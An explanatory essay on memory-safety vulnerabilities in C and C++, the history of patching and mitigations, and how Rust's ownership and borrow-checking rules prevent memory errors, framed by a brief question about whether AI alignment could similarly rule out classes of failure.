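# How memory-safe languages remove a class of security bugs, and whether AI alignment has a similar route

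## Memory errors and the cycle of attack and patch

A memory-safe program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to use at that moment. Breaking this rule is a memory error. Many memory errors at worst crash the program, but some let an attacker read secrets or take over the machine, and these are called memory-safety vulnerabilities. C and C++, the languages used for most operating systems, browsers and other low-level software, leave it to the programmer to avoid memory errors. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python, C# and Rust prevent them in ordinary code through language rules and checks made while the program runs.

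For decades, makers of C and C++ software dealt with memory-safety vulnerabilities mostly by finding and fixing them one at a time. Since about 2019, several large software makers have begun writing new code in memory-safe languages instead, and Google has reported a steep fall in these vulnerabilities in Android. AI alignment is the field that tries to keep AI systems from pursuing aims or showing behavior that their developers and users did not intend. Much of the work there also consists of finding failures and correcting them, and it is not obvious whether anyone could rule out a whole kind of failure in advance.

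### How a program uses memory

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, each big enough for one letter of English text. A cell's number is its address. When a program needs to store something, such as a user's name, it reserves a block of neighboring cells and keeps the block's address in a variable called a pointer. To read the name later, it goes to the address in the pointer. Nothing in the cells marks where the name ends and the next item begins, or whether the block still belongs to the part of the program that holds the pointer.

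A program's own bookkeeping is stored in the same memory as its data. For instance, when one routine calls another, the machine stores the address where the first routine should resume, often close to the data that the routine is handling. Memory is also limited, so a program releases blocks it has finished with, and a component called the allocator reassigns that memory for other purposes.

A buffer overflow is a read or write past the end of a block of memory. Suppose a programmer reserves 16 cells for a name typed into a login form and forgets to check the name's length. If a visitor sends 40 characters, the copying routine fills the 16 cells and writes the other 24 characters over whatever the program stored next to them. If that was part of a picture, the picture comes out wrong. If it was the address where the program should resume, the program treats the visitor's characters as an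 address, jumps there, and usually crashes. An attacker who has studied the program may be able to choose text that makes it do what the attacker wants instead of crashing. Overflows in reading are harder to notice. A program that sends back 40 cells from a block of 16 reveals 24 cells of other data, which may include a password.

A use-after-free error occurs when a program uses a block of memory after giving it back to the allocator. For example, a browser reserves a block to describe an image on a web page. A script on the page removes the image and the browser returns the block, but the part of the browser that redraws the window still has the old pointer. The allocator then gives the same memory to some text from the page. At the next redraw, the browser follows the old pointer and treats that text, which the page's author chose, as the description of an image. Each step looks reasonable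 on its own, but the order is wrong, and the lines that release the block may be far from the lines that use it.

Security engineers distinguish spatial errors, in which a program accesses the wrong place in memory, from temporal errors, in which it accesses memory at the wrong time. In slides from Microsoft (2020), Matt Miller ranked out-of-bounds access to the heap, the region from which programs borrow blocks as they run, as the leading type of bug behind the company's vulnerabilities. Use-after-free, a temporal error, came second. Neither is new. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, by Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, describes a 1970s project that recorded more than 100 errors from six operating systems. One of the project's categories was the failure to withdraw access to an object after its release, which is very close to what programmers now call use-after-free.

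### Why C and C++ let these errors through

Preventing an overflow requires comparing each access with the length of the block, which takes time. C does not make this comparison, and for text it does not even record the length. A piece of text in C ends at the first cell that holds a zero, and a routine that copies it continues until it reaches that zero. C++ inherited much of this. Its standard libraries could do basic checks, but they assume the code calling them is correct "for speed", according to *Memory safety*, a page by Chromium, the project that builds the code underneath Google's Chrome browser.

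Other languages were available early on. Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965, was written mostly in PL/I, where every piece of text has a stated maximum length and the compiled program cuts off whatever does not fit. Karger and Schell, who had broken into Multics for the US Air Force, reviewed its published security problems in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) and found essentially no buffer overflows. They judged that a programmer had to work hard to avoid overflows in C, whereas PL/I made them hard to write. Some of the credit belongs to the Multics hardware, which refused to run data as code and stopped most accesses past the end of a memory segment. Overflows were still possible, but Multics is decent evidence, from long before Rust, that the choice of language changes how often programmers make this mistake.

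C and C++ became dominant anyway. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) gives the reasons: C++ is very fast, needs little memory or disk space, behaves predictably and runs on almost anything. Those qualities are hard to give up in an operating system or a browser.

Attackers like memory errors because a single one can give them so much control. A logic mistake in a payment form might let someone alter a payment, but a memory error in the same program might let them change any of its data or decide what it does next, which gives them whatever powers the program has. Google describes memory-safety vulnerabilities as more severe and versatile than other types, more often reachable remotely and more likely to be used maliciously. In October 2024 Google estimated, from an internal analysis, that they made up 75% of the CVEs (publicly identified vulnerabilities) used in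 zero-day exploits, which are attacks that begin before a fix exists. Android's *Memory safety* describes memory errors as the overwhelming majority of the zero-day attacks listed by Google's Project Zero team. Both statements cover only detected attacks.

### The 70% figures

The most quoted figure in this field is 70%, and it has more than one source. In July 2019 Microsoft stated that about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which it assigned a CVE each year were memory-safety issues. Two days later Microsoft (2019) added that the proportion had stayed almost the same for over a decade. Microsoft's figure includes vulnerabilities of every severity.

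Chromium reported the same figure in 2020, but for a narrower set of bugs. The project counted 912 security bugs of high or critical severity, all found since 2015 and all affecting the Stable channel, the version that ordinary users run. Around 70% were memory-safety problems, and half of those were use-after-free, which is very roughly 640 and 320 bugs respectively.

The agreement between the two deserves only limited weight. Miller's slides, which collected figures from across the industry, gave about 60% for Chrome's high-severity vulnerabilities, 66% for Apple's iOS 12 and 72% for macOS 10.14. A range of 60% to 75% is probably the fairest summary of that period. These are all shares of known vulnerabilities in large products that contain a great deal of C and C++, so they are weak evidence about software in general. They also don't show whether the number of vulnerabilities is rising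 or falling. The figures date from before the move to memory-safe languages had much effect, which makes them useful as a baseline.

### "Penetrate and patch"

Those counts come from a repeated routine. A researcher or an attacker finds a flaw. The maker confirms it, judges its severity, assigns a CVE, then writes and releases a fix, in Microsoft's case usually on a set Tuesday. Users install the fix, some of them late, and then somebody finds another flaw. This attack-and-patch cycle repairs each flaw only after someone finds it, and leaves the cause in place.

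By the 1970s, security researchers called this cycle "penetrate and patch", and they were already unhappy with it. In *Computer Security*, an article for fellow Air Force officers, Schell (1979) recounted his years on "tiger teams", groups with official permission to break into military computers. Every system he helped test showed serious weaknesses within hours or days. One organization put substantial effort into repairing a system called GCOS, but the team got around the repairs. Honeywell, which made Multics, built a new machine that corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team broke into it through a hole that the corrections had created.

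Schell thought the method was unsound, however skilled the people using it were. New testers tended to find new holes, even after an earlier team had found all it could. Fixes were likely to contain flaws too, because the original holes came from oversights in difficult design problems and the person writing the fix faced the same difficulty. The defender also had to find every hole, because an attacker needed only one. Testing all possible programs against a system could in principle show whether it was secure, but he reckoned this would take longer than the sun would last.

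Others in government service came to similar views. Karger and Schell wrote in their original 1974 Multics report that patches could not make existing systems secure, and that a tiger team can show that vulnerabilities exist but never that none remain. The US National Bureau of Standards (1976) warned that the repairs it listed would only reduce the number of ways in. In 1994 Landwehr and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory described "penetrate and patch" as the paradigm of early computer security and reported that the task had in most cases proved unending. Marcus Ranum, who invented the proxy firewall, ranked penetrate and patch third in his list of bad security ideas, which Coding Horror reproduces in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*.

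The practice has had defenders. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) calls the idea essential in the rest of its title. Among the critics, Landwehr and colleagues held that even a well-designed system needs testing, because programmers can reintroduce in the code a flaw that the design had avoided. Karger and Schell agreed that penetration tests find some classes of flaw for repair, and nobody proposed leaving a known hole open. Two narrower criticisms still seem right: patching does little to slow the arrival of new flaws, and a failed break-in is weak evidence that a system is safe.

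Most of the security holes Schell described were not memory errors, so his argument is about the method, not this class of bug. He favored a "security kernel", a small piece of software and hardware that every access to information must pass through, built from a mathematical model that its designers could prove sound. Errors elsewhere in the system would then not compromise secrecy. The Air Force stopped the work in 1976, when about $8 million of it was done and, by Schell's figures, about $10 million remained.

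### Three generations of response

In 2024, Google divided the industry's past efforts against memory-safety vulnerabilities into three generations: reactive patching, mitigations, and the deliberate search for bugs, mainly by fuzzing.

Reactive patching requires makers to keep staff for frequent incidents and burdens users with constant updates. Users also remain exposed to flaws that nobody has reported and, for a time, to flaws that are publicly known. Phones add to the work of fixing and testing because device makers often modify low-level code, and each modified version needs attention. New bugs keep coming because a patch changes only a few lines and doesn't affect what the next programmer writes. Skilled programmers introduce these bugs too. Miller, who presented Microsoft's figures on the subject, showed his audience a memory-safety vulnerability that he himself had introduced into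 the core of Windows in 2016. Another researcher found it, and it has a CVE number from 2019.

A mitigation makes a bug harder to exploit without removing it, which is roughly how Microsoft (2013) described the countermeasures in Windows. One example is the stack canary. The compiler places a value that an attacker should not be able to guess in front of the return address, which records where the program should resume when a routine finishes. The routine checks the value before it finishes. An overflow that reaches the return address will normally have changed the canary first, so the program stops. Another example, control-flow integrity, checks before certain jumps that the compiler allowed for the destination. *Exploit Mitigation*, a set of university lecture slides by Weaver (2019), sums up the effect as turning memory errors into crashes. A crash is still a failure, but it is much better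 for the user than a successful attack.

There is good reason to think that mitigations did their job. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (2016) counts the company's vulnerabilities of the two most dangerous types, those that let an attacker run code from a distance or gain extra privileges. (The count is not limited to memory errors.)

| Year of patch | Vulnerabilities of these types | Known to be exploited within 30 days of the patch |
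|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 121 | 24 |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 |

The share of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited fell from about 20% to about 4% over the nine years, while the number of vulnerabilities more than tripled. Microsoft credited its mitigations for the drop. They probably caused much of it, but Miller later noted that many attackers had moved to other tactics, such as phishing for passwords, and that exploitation now tends to begin with targeted attacks, which are presumably harder to detect. The rise in the number of vulnerabilities is easier to interpret, since mitigations were never meant to reduce that number.

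These defenses also use computing resources every time the program runs. Google complains that this sets security against other product requirements. Chrome, for example, confines risky code in a sandbox, a separate process with few powers, so that a successful attack on it gains little. But each process uses memory, and on Android more processes mean that the phone shuts down other apps and tabs more often. Chromium's developers concluded that they were reaching the limits of the approach. Attackers also adapt. The abstract of linux.conf.au's *Security Vulnerability Mitigations* (2019) names return-oriented programming as a newer threat. The attacker strings together fragments of the program's own code, which gets around a ban on running data as code. Miller's *Trends and Challenges in the Vulnerability Mitigation Landscape* (2019) describes a two-decade shift from easy attacks on a single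 overflow to long, expensive chains of several exploits. Some buyers could still afford these chains.

Developers use fuzzing to find memory errors before attackers do. A fuzzer runs a program on very many generated inputs, most of them malformed, and watches for failures. Developers usually combine it with a sanitizer, extra code that reports memory errors as they happen, because many would otherwise go unnoticed. By October 2024, OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for open-source projects, had helped people find and fix over 8,800 vulnerabilities in 850 projects. Running the fuzzer is perhaps the smaller part of the work. Somebody has to sort through what Microsoft called "haystacks of crashes", trace each one to its cause and persuade a busy team to fix it, and Google reports that without constant pressure teams fuzz too little of their code. Even thorough fuzzing can only reveal errors on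 the inputs it tries, the same limitation Schell saw in tiger teams, and researchers have kept finding vulnerabilities in heavily fuzzed programs. Meanwhile, the same developers are writing new code in the same language, which can introduce new memory errors.

By 2019 Microsoft had all three of these in place, together with code review, training, and tools that analyze code without running it, yet the memory-safety share of its CVEs had hardly moved. The effort may still have helped, because many of the same measures also catch other bugs, and the share could have stayed level while both kinds became rarer per line of code as the amount of code grew. But Microsoft itself judged that tools and guidance were not preventing this class of vulnerability.

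### Defense by construction

The alternative, defense by construction, is to build software so that a whole class of flaw cannot be written or cannot take effect. Google calls its version Safe Coding, which puts security rules into the programming language, the automatic checks on code and the design of the components that programmers use. Google says this approach had already worked against cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run inside someone else's web page.

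Memory-safe languages let software makers claim more than the earlier responses did. After patching, a maker can claim that the known flaws are gone, and after fuzzing, that a certain amount of searching found no more. If a language prevents code that breaks a rule from compiling or running, its users can claim that all the code they write in it follows that rule, including code no one has tested, provided the language itself is implemented correctly. Such languages also shift responsibility, as Microsoft put it, from the developer of each feature to the developers of the language, who are far fewer.

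Miller judged candidate solutions by whether they cover the whole class of bug, whether they can be enforced, whether someone can verify that they are in force, and how much they hinder developers. C++ with stricter rules and added checks does fairly well on some kinds of overflow, but he found errors of object lifetime, such as use-after-free, hard to eliminate this way. C# covers both, but like Java it normally relies on a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and reclaims memory no longer in use. The collector takes memory and processor time at moments the programmer does not fully control. Miller called C# a wonderful language but unsuitable for many kinds of systems software. Because of the garbage collector's demands, operating systems and browsers stayed largely in C and C++ for decades while memory-safe languages were common elsewhere. Rust, which began at Mozilla, the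 maker of Firefox, attracted Microsoft's interest in 2019 because it promised the same protection without a garbage collector, by doing much of the checking before the program runs.

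## How Rust's compiler rules out memory errors

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor. Rust's compiler also checks the code against rules about memory. If a line breaks a rule, the compiler prints an error and produces no program.

The rules come from the observation that a use-after-free error needs two routes to one block of memory. The program releases or relocates the block by one route, then follows the other to where the block used to be. Having two routes (aliasing) is harmless if the data never changes, and changing the data (mutation) is harmless if only one route leads to it. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) describes keeping aliasing and mutation apart as the essential idea of Rust's type system, the part of the language that classifies values and limits what code may do with them.

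### One owner for each value

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, usually a variable. A variable exists only within its scope, a stretch of code that is often the body of one routine. At the end of the owner's scope, the compiler inserts the instruction that releases the value's memory, so the programmer doesn't have to. If a value had two owners, its memory would be released twice, which is another error that attackers can exploit.

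Ownership can pass from one variable to another. Suppose a routine builds a list of names and passes it to a second routine, `archive`. The machine copies the list's address but not the names, so two variables hold the same address. The compiler treats the variable in `archive` as the new owner and adds code to release the list when `archive` finishes. The compiler rejects the program if a later line in the first routine uses the list.

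Rust took the idea of automatic release at the end of a scope from C++. The same mechanism closes files and releases locks. According to *Safe Systems Programming in Rust*, an overview article from the RustBelt project, Rust's type system, unlike C++'s, can guarantee that no code uses a value after its release.

### Borrowing and lifetimes

Rust lets code borrow a value through a reference, which is a pointer subject to certain rules, without changing the value's owner. With ownership alone, code that calls a function to add a name to a list would have to give the function ownership of the list and then take it back, which would be tedious.

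A shared reference allows only reading, and any number of them can exist at once. A mutable reference allows changes, but while it is in use, the program can't access the value any other way. A value can therefore have either many readers or one writer at a time, so code that holds a shared reference can normally rely on the data staying the same. In C, marking a pointer `const` stops the current routine from changing the data through that pointer, but other routines can still change the data.

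Each reference has a lifetime, the stretch of the program over which code may use it. The compiler usually infers that this runs from the line that creates the reference to the last line that uses it. The borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces these rules, makes sure that no reference outlives the value it points to and that no two conflicting borrows overlap. The browser code from the previous section that redraws a removed image would not compile with an ordinary Rust reference, because the reference would outlive the image.

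### A worked example: the array that moves

A growable array, called a vector in both Rust and C++, keeps its elements next to each other in one block of memory. When the program appends an element to a full block, the vector reserves a bigger block, copies the elements into it and releases the old one. The following C++ program keeps a reference to the first element, appends a fourth, then prints the first.

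```cpp
1  std::vector<int> scores = {10, 20, 30};
2  int& first = scores[0];
3  scores.push_back(40);
4  std::cout << first;
```

After line 2, `first` holds the address of the number 10. If the block has no room left at line 3, which is typical for a vector created this way, line 3 puts all four numbers in a new block and returns the old one to the allocator. `first` still holds the old address, so reading from it on line 4 is a use-after-free error.

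C++ accepts all four lines. The type of `first` records that it refers to an integer, but not which vector the integer belongs to or how long the address stays valid. C++ manuals warn that appending can invalidate references, but the programmer has to act on the warning. Line 4 has undefined behavior, meaning that the language does not specify any result. *What Is Ownership?*, a chapter in Brown University's edition of the standard Rust textbook, lists some possible outcomes: nobody notices anything, the program crashes, or it runs normally until an attacker finds the right input. Here the program may well print 10, because nothing has overwritten the old block yet. It would also print 10 if the vector had spare room. A test could easily pass, and the bug would appear only with a longer list.

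The mistake is easy to see when the four lines are together. In a large program, the append may be several calls away from the reference, in code that someone else recently changed. *Safe Systems Programming in Rust* says it is often nearly impossible to tell whether appending to a given vector will invalidate a pointer that another part of the program still needs.

The Rust version is almost the same.

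```rust
1  let mut scores = vec![10, 20, 30];
2  let first = &scores[0];
3  scores.push(40);
4  println!("{first}");
```

The compiler rejects it at line 3, with the message "cannot borrow `scores` as mutable because it is also borrowed as immutable". To get there, it goes through these steps:

1. Line 2 borrows from `scores`. The declaration of the indexing operation gives the same lifetime to the reference that goes in (to the vector) and the one that comes out (to the element). As long as `first` is in use, the whole vector therefore counts as borrowed for reading.
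2. Line 4 uses `first`, so the lifetime has to reach from line 2 to line 4.
3. Line 3 calls `push`, whose declaration asks for a mutable reference to the vector.
4. A mutable borrow on line 3 would fall inside the shared borrow that runs from line 2 to line 4. The rule of many readers or one writer forbids this.

The program would compile without line 4, since the borrow would end before the append. It would also compile if lines 3 and 4 were swapped, or if line 2 copied the number instead of referring to it. Brown University's *Storing Lists of Values with Vectors* uses nearly the same program and notes that it looks as if it should work, since a change at the end of a list seems unrelated to its beginning. Google's *Borrow Errors*, a page from a Rust course, gives a common variant in which a loop appends to the vector it is iterating over. The compiler rejects that too, because the loop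 holds a reference into the vector.

In these steps, the compiler reads only the declaration of `push`, not the code inside it. It would do the same if the append were ten calls deep, because each routine along the way would have to declare that it needs a mutable reference. Whether anything still needs a block of memory depends on the whole program. Dullien (2025), in *Is this memory safety here in the room with us?*, argues that Rust's types turn this global question into many local ones. The compiler proves a small fact about each routine, and together these facts form a proof about the program. This is probably the main reason the method works on programs with millions of lines. The drawback is that programmers sometimes have to write lifetimes into their declarations, for example when a routine takes two references and returns one of them.

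### Threads and data races

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. A data race occurs when two threads access the same data without coordinating and at least one of them writes. Java and Go allow data races, but Rust's compiler rejects them in safe code, mostly through the rule already described. Two threads may read a vector through shared references, but if one of them tries to append to it, the program does not compile.

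Some library types allow changes through a shared reference, so the rule alone does not make them safe. One of these is `Rc`, which lets a value have several owners by counting them and releases the value when the count reaches zero. If the count is 2 and two threads each add an owner at the same instant, both can read 2 and write 3, although there are now four owners. When three of them are gone, the count reaches zero and the library releases the memory while the fourth still has a pointer to it. Another type, `Arc`, prevents this with a slower processor instruction that reads and updates the count in one step.

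Rust uses marker traits, which label types but contain no code, to stop programmers from sharing `Rc` between threads. `Send` marks types whose values may pass to another thread, and `Sync` marks types to which several threads may hold shared references. The compiler works out the labels for most types from their parts. `Rc` is not marked `Send`, and the library routine that starts a thread accepts only data that is, so a programmer who uses `Rc` where `Arc` is needed gets a compile error. This check lets Rust programmers use the faster `Rc` safely where data stays within one thread. C++ has no such check, and its standard library offers only the slower, thread-safe reference counting for programs with threads because its designers considered a faster kind too risky.

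When threads need to change the same data, the programmer can put the data inside a `Mutex`, a lock that gives a mutable reference to one thread at a time while the others wait. The lock operates at run time, but the compiler prevents safe code from reaching the data except through the `Mutex`.

### Checks that wait until the program runs

Rust deals with temporal errors mostly at compile time and with spatial errors mostly at run time. A compiler cannot generally determine whether an index will fall inside an array, because the index may be a number that a user types into a form. Safe Rust therefore compares the index with the array's length on every access. Safe code also cannot do arithmetic on a pointer and then follow it.

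If a program tries to read element 100 of a five-element vector, the comparison fails and the program panics. A panic stops the current thread, and if that is the main thread, it usually stops the whole program. Programmers who expect bad indexes can call `get`, which returns a value meaning "nothing there" so that the program can prompt the user for another number. A Rust version of the login form from the previous section would stop before writing past its 16 cells, so the attacker could not overwrite the neighboring data and redirect the program.

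A panic can still do damage. Someone who finds an input that triggers it can shut down a server repeatedly, and a panic in a medical device might be worse. But the panic doesn't give the attacker control of the machine. The comparisons also take time, although Dullien notes that the compiler can often remove them when it can prove the index is in range.

Programmers can also delay the borrowing checks until the program runs. The library type `RefCell` counts the active references to its contents and panics if code tries to borrow them mutably while another reference is active. Brown University's *RefCell&lt;T&gt; and the Interior Mutability Pattern* gives two drawbacks: the counting slows the program slightly, and a mistake may not show up until customers are using the software. For these reasons, Rust checks borrows at compile time unless the programmer chooses otherwise.

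### Why not a garbage collector?

Java, Kotlin and Go check array bounds at run time, much as Rust does, but they prevent temporal errors with a garbage collector. The programmer never releases memory, and the collector reclaims only blocks that the program can no longer reach, so no pointer can lead to released memory. In Java, the example with the scores could not cause a use-after-free error, because the old block would stay allocated as long as anything referred to it. Garbage collection is easier on the programmer than Rust's approach, and it is the better choice for a great deal of software.

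Rust catches some errors at compile time that Java leaves until run time. A Java program may throw an exception if it changes a collection while looping over it or dereferences a null reference. Rust's compiler rejects both errors in safe code.

The bigger objection is the extra time and memory that garbage collection needs. To find out which blocks the program can still reach, the collector has to follow pointers across the program's whole memory. Dullien points out that this suits current hardware less well than it suited the machines of around 1960, when garbage collection was new. Reading from memory then took between one and five processor cycles. It now takes hundreds, and the processor has to finish each read in a chain of pointers before it can start the next. He cites measurements by Hertz and Berger from 2005, in which garbage collection needed about five times as much memory to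 match the speed of manual management. With twice the memory, it used over 50% more cycles. Collectors have had two decades to improve, so these figures may be out of date, but collectors still need extra memory to run faster.

Garbage collection causes more problems for operating systems than for most programs. A kernel, the core of the operating system, has to respond to hardware promptly, so an occasional long pause matters more than the average speed. It also shares the machine with every application, so any memory it wastes is unavailable to them. Kernel programmers need to control the position of every byte, because a device such as a network card reads each field of a message from an exact position. Java does not allow this control. For example, a Java array of objects holds pointers to objects stored elsewhere. Finally, the collector is itself a program that normally relies on an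 operating system to supply its memory and threads.

Some languages count references instead. Swift, Apple's language for its phones and computers, releases a block as soon as its last reference disappears, and Dullien thinks Apple chose reference counting to save memory and therefore battery power. Counting avoids the long searches, but each object needs space for its count, and a thread that only reads the data may still have to write to the count. Rust offers reference counting through `Rc` and `Arc`, and otherwise decides at compile time where to release each value.

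### Correct programs that the compiler refuses

Line 3 of the Rust program above would produce the same error even if the programmer had reserved space for 100 numbers in advance, which guarantees that appending a fourth won't move the array. The borrow checker ignores the vector's capacity, so it rejects this correct program along with incorrect ones that have the same structure.

No amount of engineering would remove this problem entirely. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Memory errors inherit the difficulty. Take any program that commits no memory error, and add a line at the end that reads released memory. The new program commits a memory error only if the original one finishes. A tool that could always tell whether a program will commit a memory error could therefore also tell whether any program will finish,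 which Turing showed to be impossible. (The proof assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to go through.)

Any automatic checker must therefore miss some errors, reject some correct programs, or sometimes fail to give an answer. Rust's designers chose to reject some correct programs. Brown University defends this choice by arguing that rejecting a correct program inconveniences the programmer, while accepting an incorrect one would make Rust's guarantees worthless.

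The best-known data structure that Rust's rules make difficult is the doubly linked list, in which each item points to both the next item and the previous one. A program can therefore move through the list in either direction and remove an item from the middle without disturbing the rest. Call three neighboring items A, B and C. Both A and C point to B, and both pointers must stay usable while the program changes B. This combines aliasing with mutation, which ordinary Rust references do not allow. Giving A ownership of B doesn't help, because C's pointer to B would then count as a borrow, and B could not change while the borrow lasted.

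There are ways around this, each with a cost:

- The programmer can combine `Rc` with `RefCell`, which counts the owners and checks the borrows at run time. The program becomes slower, and items that own each other in a circle may never reach a count of zero, so their memory stays in use for good.
- The items can go into one big vector and refer to each other by position number. The compiler has no objection, but it does not track what the numbers mean. If the program deletes item 7 and puts something else in its place, an old "7" leads to the wrong item. Dullien calls this a "typesafe" use-after-free. It cannot corrupt memory outside the vector, but the program may still do the wrong thing.
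- A library author can write the list in unsafe Rust, marked sections of code in which the programmer and not the compiler answers for some of the rules.

Rust is also harder to learn because its compiler rejects some safe programs. Crichton, Gray and Krishnamurthi found in *A Grounded Conceptual Model for Ownership Types in Rust* that learners could not work out why a rejected program would or would not misbehave. An experienced C++ programmer who knows that the vector has room may rightly think the compiler is wrong about that one program.

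Some engineers prove that their C programs have no memory errors. Dullien gives the example of Airbus, which checks its aircraft software with an analysis tool called ASTRÉE. The programs allocate no memory while running, and the engineers developed the code and the tool together. This kind of proof adds no run-time overhead, but development costs far more than in the rest of the industry, and very little existing software would pass. Programmers give up less with Rust but get a narrower guarantee, since a Rust program may still panic.

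### What researchers have proved, and on what conditions

The compiler would reject the code inside Rust's growable array, `Vec`, if it were not marked unsafe. For speed, a `Vec` manages its own block of memory and tracks which part holds real elements, and the compiler cannot confirm that it never reads the empty part. The standard library therefore uses unsafe Rust in parts of `Vec`, `Rc`, `Arc` and `Mutex`, behind interfaces designed so that ordinary code cannot misuse them. Millions of lines of safe code depend on a few thousand lines that people checked by hand.

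Ideally, a type soundness theorem would show that any program the compiler's checks accept has no undefined behavior. But the usual proof method covers only programs written entirely in the checked part of a language. That excludes nearly all real Rust programs, because they use the standard library, which contains unchecked code.

RustBelt, a project by Jung and colleagues, includes unsafe code in its safety proof. It defines each type by how its values behave, regardless of the language features used to build them. Each library interface has a contract, which requires the outputs to behave as their types demand whenever the inputs do. The proof has three parts. First, any code that passes the checks of the safe language meets its contract. Second, a complete program that meets its contract never shows undefined behavior. Third, each library with unsafe code inside needs a separate proof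 that it meets its contract. The team proved the first two parts in general, and the third for several important libraries, including `Arc`, `Rc`, `RefCell` and `Mutex`. A program called Coq checked every step.

The combined result is that a program is safe if its only unsafe code is in libraries that meet their contracts. But many Rust programmers write a little unsafe code of their own, and very few could prove that it meets its contract. The result also covers only λRust, a simplified language that the team designed because nobody had formally described all of Rust. λRust left out traits, Rust's general system for describing what types can do, and used a simplified model of how threads see each other's writes. Later work extended the proof to a more realistic model of threads, but as of 2021 traits were still missing, and they had already caused subtle bugs.

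The worry that led to the project was justified, because people had found several holes in Rust's guarantees by 2018. Some were in the type system and others in libraries, and one notorious hole came from combining libraries that each seemed safe alone. Jung and colleagues discovered another while building their model. Their proof is good evidence that Rust's central design is sound, but weaker evidence about any particular release of the compiler, which is a large program with bugs of its own.

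Rust's compiler uses the borrowing rules to make programs faster as well as safer, which raises the question of what unsafe code may do with references. Suppose a routine receives two mutable references, writes 13 through the first, writes 20 through the second, and then returns the value the first one points to. Under the rules, the two references cannot point to the same location, so the compiler may take a shortcut by skipping the last read and returning 13. But unsafe code can create two mutable references to one location and pass both to the routine, which then returns 20 without the shortcut and 13 with it. Someone has to decide whether the shortcut or the unsafe code is wrong.

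Under an earlier set of rules, Stacked Borrows, the unsafe code was at fault, but the rules also prohibited some common practices. For example, programmers who come from C often take a reference to the first element of an array, turn it into a plain pointer and use it to step through the rest. *Tree Borrows* (Villani, Hostert and colleagues, 2025) proposes more permissive rules, which record in a tree which reference each new reference came from and let each one's permissions change as the program reads and writes. The team ran the tests of the 30,000 most downloaded Rust libraries under both sets of rules, and Tree Borrows rejected 54% fewer test cases. The team also proved that most of the compiler shortcuts allowed by the old rules remain valid, except those that add a new write before the program's first original write, which they gave up to accommodate existing code.

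Such rules help only if programmers can find out when they have broken them. Villani and colleagues tested the libraries with Miri, a tool that runs a Rust program and reports undefined behavior as it happens. *BorrowSanitizer* (McCormack, Braunsdorf and colleagues) describes existing tools as too slow or too limited for programs that mix Rust with other languages, and proposes a new one that looks for violations of Tree Borrows.

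## What can still go wrong in memory-safe code

Nearly all the memory errors researchers have found in Rust programs come from unsafe Rust, the marked sections of code that the compiler does not fully check. Programs also fail in many ways unrelated to memory, and a memory-safe language does much less to prevent those failures.

### What unsafe Rust allows

A driver may control a network card by writing to a fixed address. The compiler treats this address as only a number, and nothing in the program shows that writing there is allowed. *RUDRA* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives requests to the operating system as another example. The language doesn't define what such a request does, so the compiler can't check whether it is safe.

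The keyword `unsafe` lets a programmer do five things that the compiler otherwise forbids:

- follow a raw pointer, which is a plain address with no lifetime attached
- call a function marked as unsafe, which includes most functions written in C
- use a global variable that any thread may change
- read from a union, a block of memory that can hold values of several types
- implement an unsafe trait, for example by labeling a type `Send` by hand

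An `unsafe` block leaves Rust's other checks on. The borrow checker still rejects conflicting references, and a program that uses ordinary indexing to get element 100 of a five-element vector still panics. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android security at Google, calls it a common misconception that `unsafe` turns off most of Rust's protection. He reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Many smaller projects need none, and Bae and colleagues found that 25–30% of published Rust packages use `unsafe` directly.

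### Wrapping unsafe code in a safe interface

Rust programmers usually put unsafe code inside a function that anyone can call safely. The function below returns an element of a list using `get_unchecked`, a library routine that skips the usual check of the index against the list's length.

```rust
1  fn element(list: &[i32], index: usize) -> Option<i32> {
2      if index < list.len() {
3          // SAFETY: line 2 ensures that the index is in range.
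4          Some(unsafe { *list.get_unchecked(index) })
5      } else {
6          None
7      }
8  }
```

Line 4 would read past the end of the list if the index were too large, but line 2 prevents this. Callers of `element` don't need to know that it contains unsafe code. If any call from safe code could make `element` break the memory rules, Rust programmers would call the function unsound and blame its author, even if nobody had ever made such a call.

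C programmers assign blame differently from Rust programmers, which Bae and colleagues illustrate by comparing the two languages' standard printing routines. If a C program passes a bad pointer to `printf` and crashes, nobody faults `printf`, although this kind of mistake has led to a well-known class of vulnerabilities. Rust's `println!` must not corrupt memory, whatever safe code passes to it.

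Reviewers can search for the word `unsafe` and spend most of their time on the code it marks. According to Chromium's *Rust Build Errors Guide*, a developer has to switch on a setting before a component may contain unsafe Rust. Any outside library with unsafe code needs a security review before it ships, and Chromium doesn't allow high-privilege processes to use libraries that don't pass.

But the 4% figure understates how much code reviewers have to read. If the programmer had typed `<=` instead of `<` on line 2, the program would read one element too far, and the mistake would be in safe code, two lines above the unsafe block. In larger libraries, an unsafe block may depend on a length that a distant routine updates, so the reviewer has to check every routine that can change that length.

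Google's experience suggests that the arrangement still works well. Android has roughly 5 million lines of Rust, of which about 4%, or 200,000 lines, are unsafe. At the density Vander Stoep gives for Android's older C and C++, about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, those 200,000 lines would contain around 200. By November 2025 Google had found one. The Rust code is younger and people have had less time to search it, but that alone would hardly explain such a large gap. Vander Stoep says his team doesn't know the reason for certain. He suggests the checks that Rust still applies in unsafe code, the habit of wrapping that code so that a programmer can reason about it locally, and the extra attention reviewers give it.

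### Four failures in real software

The one vulnerability in Android's count was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google found it before any public release and assigned it CVE-2025-48530 so that the fix would get priority. An attacker could not have exploited it on most phones, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, which no code may access. A write that runs past the end of a block hits a guard page and crashes the program.

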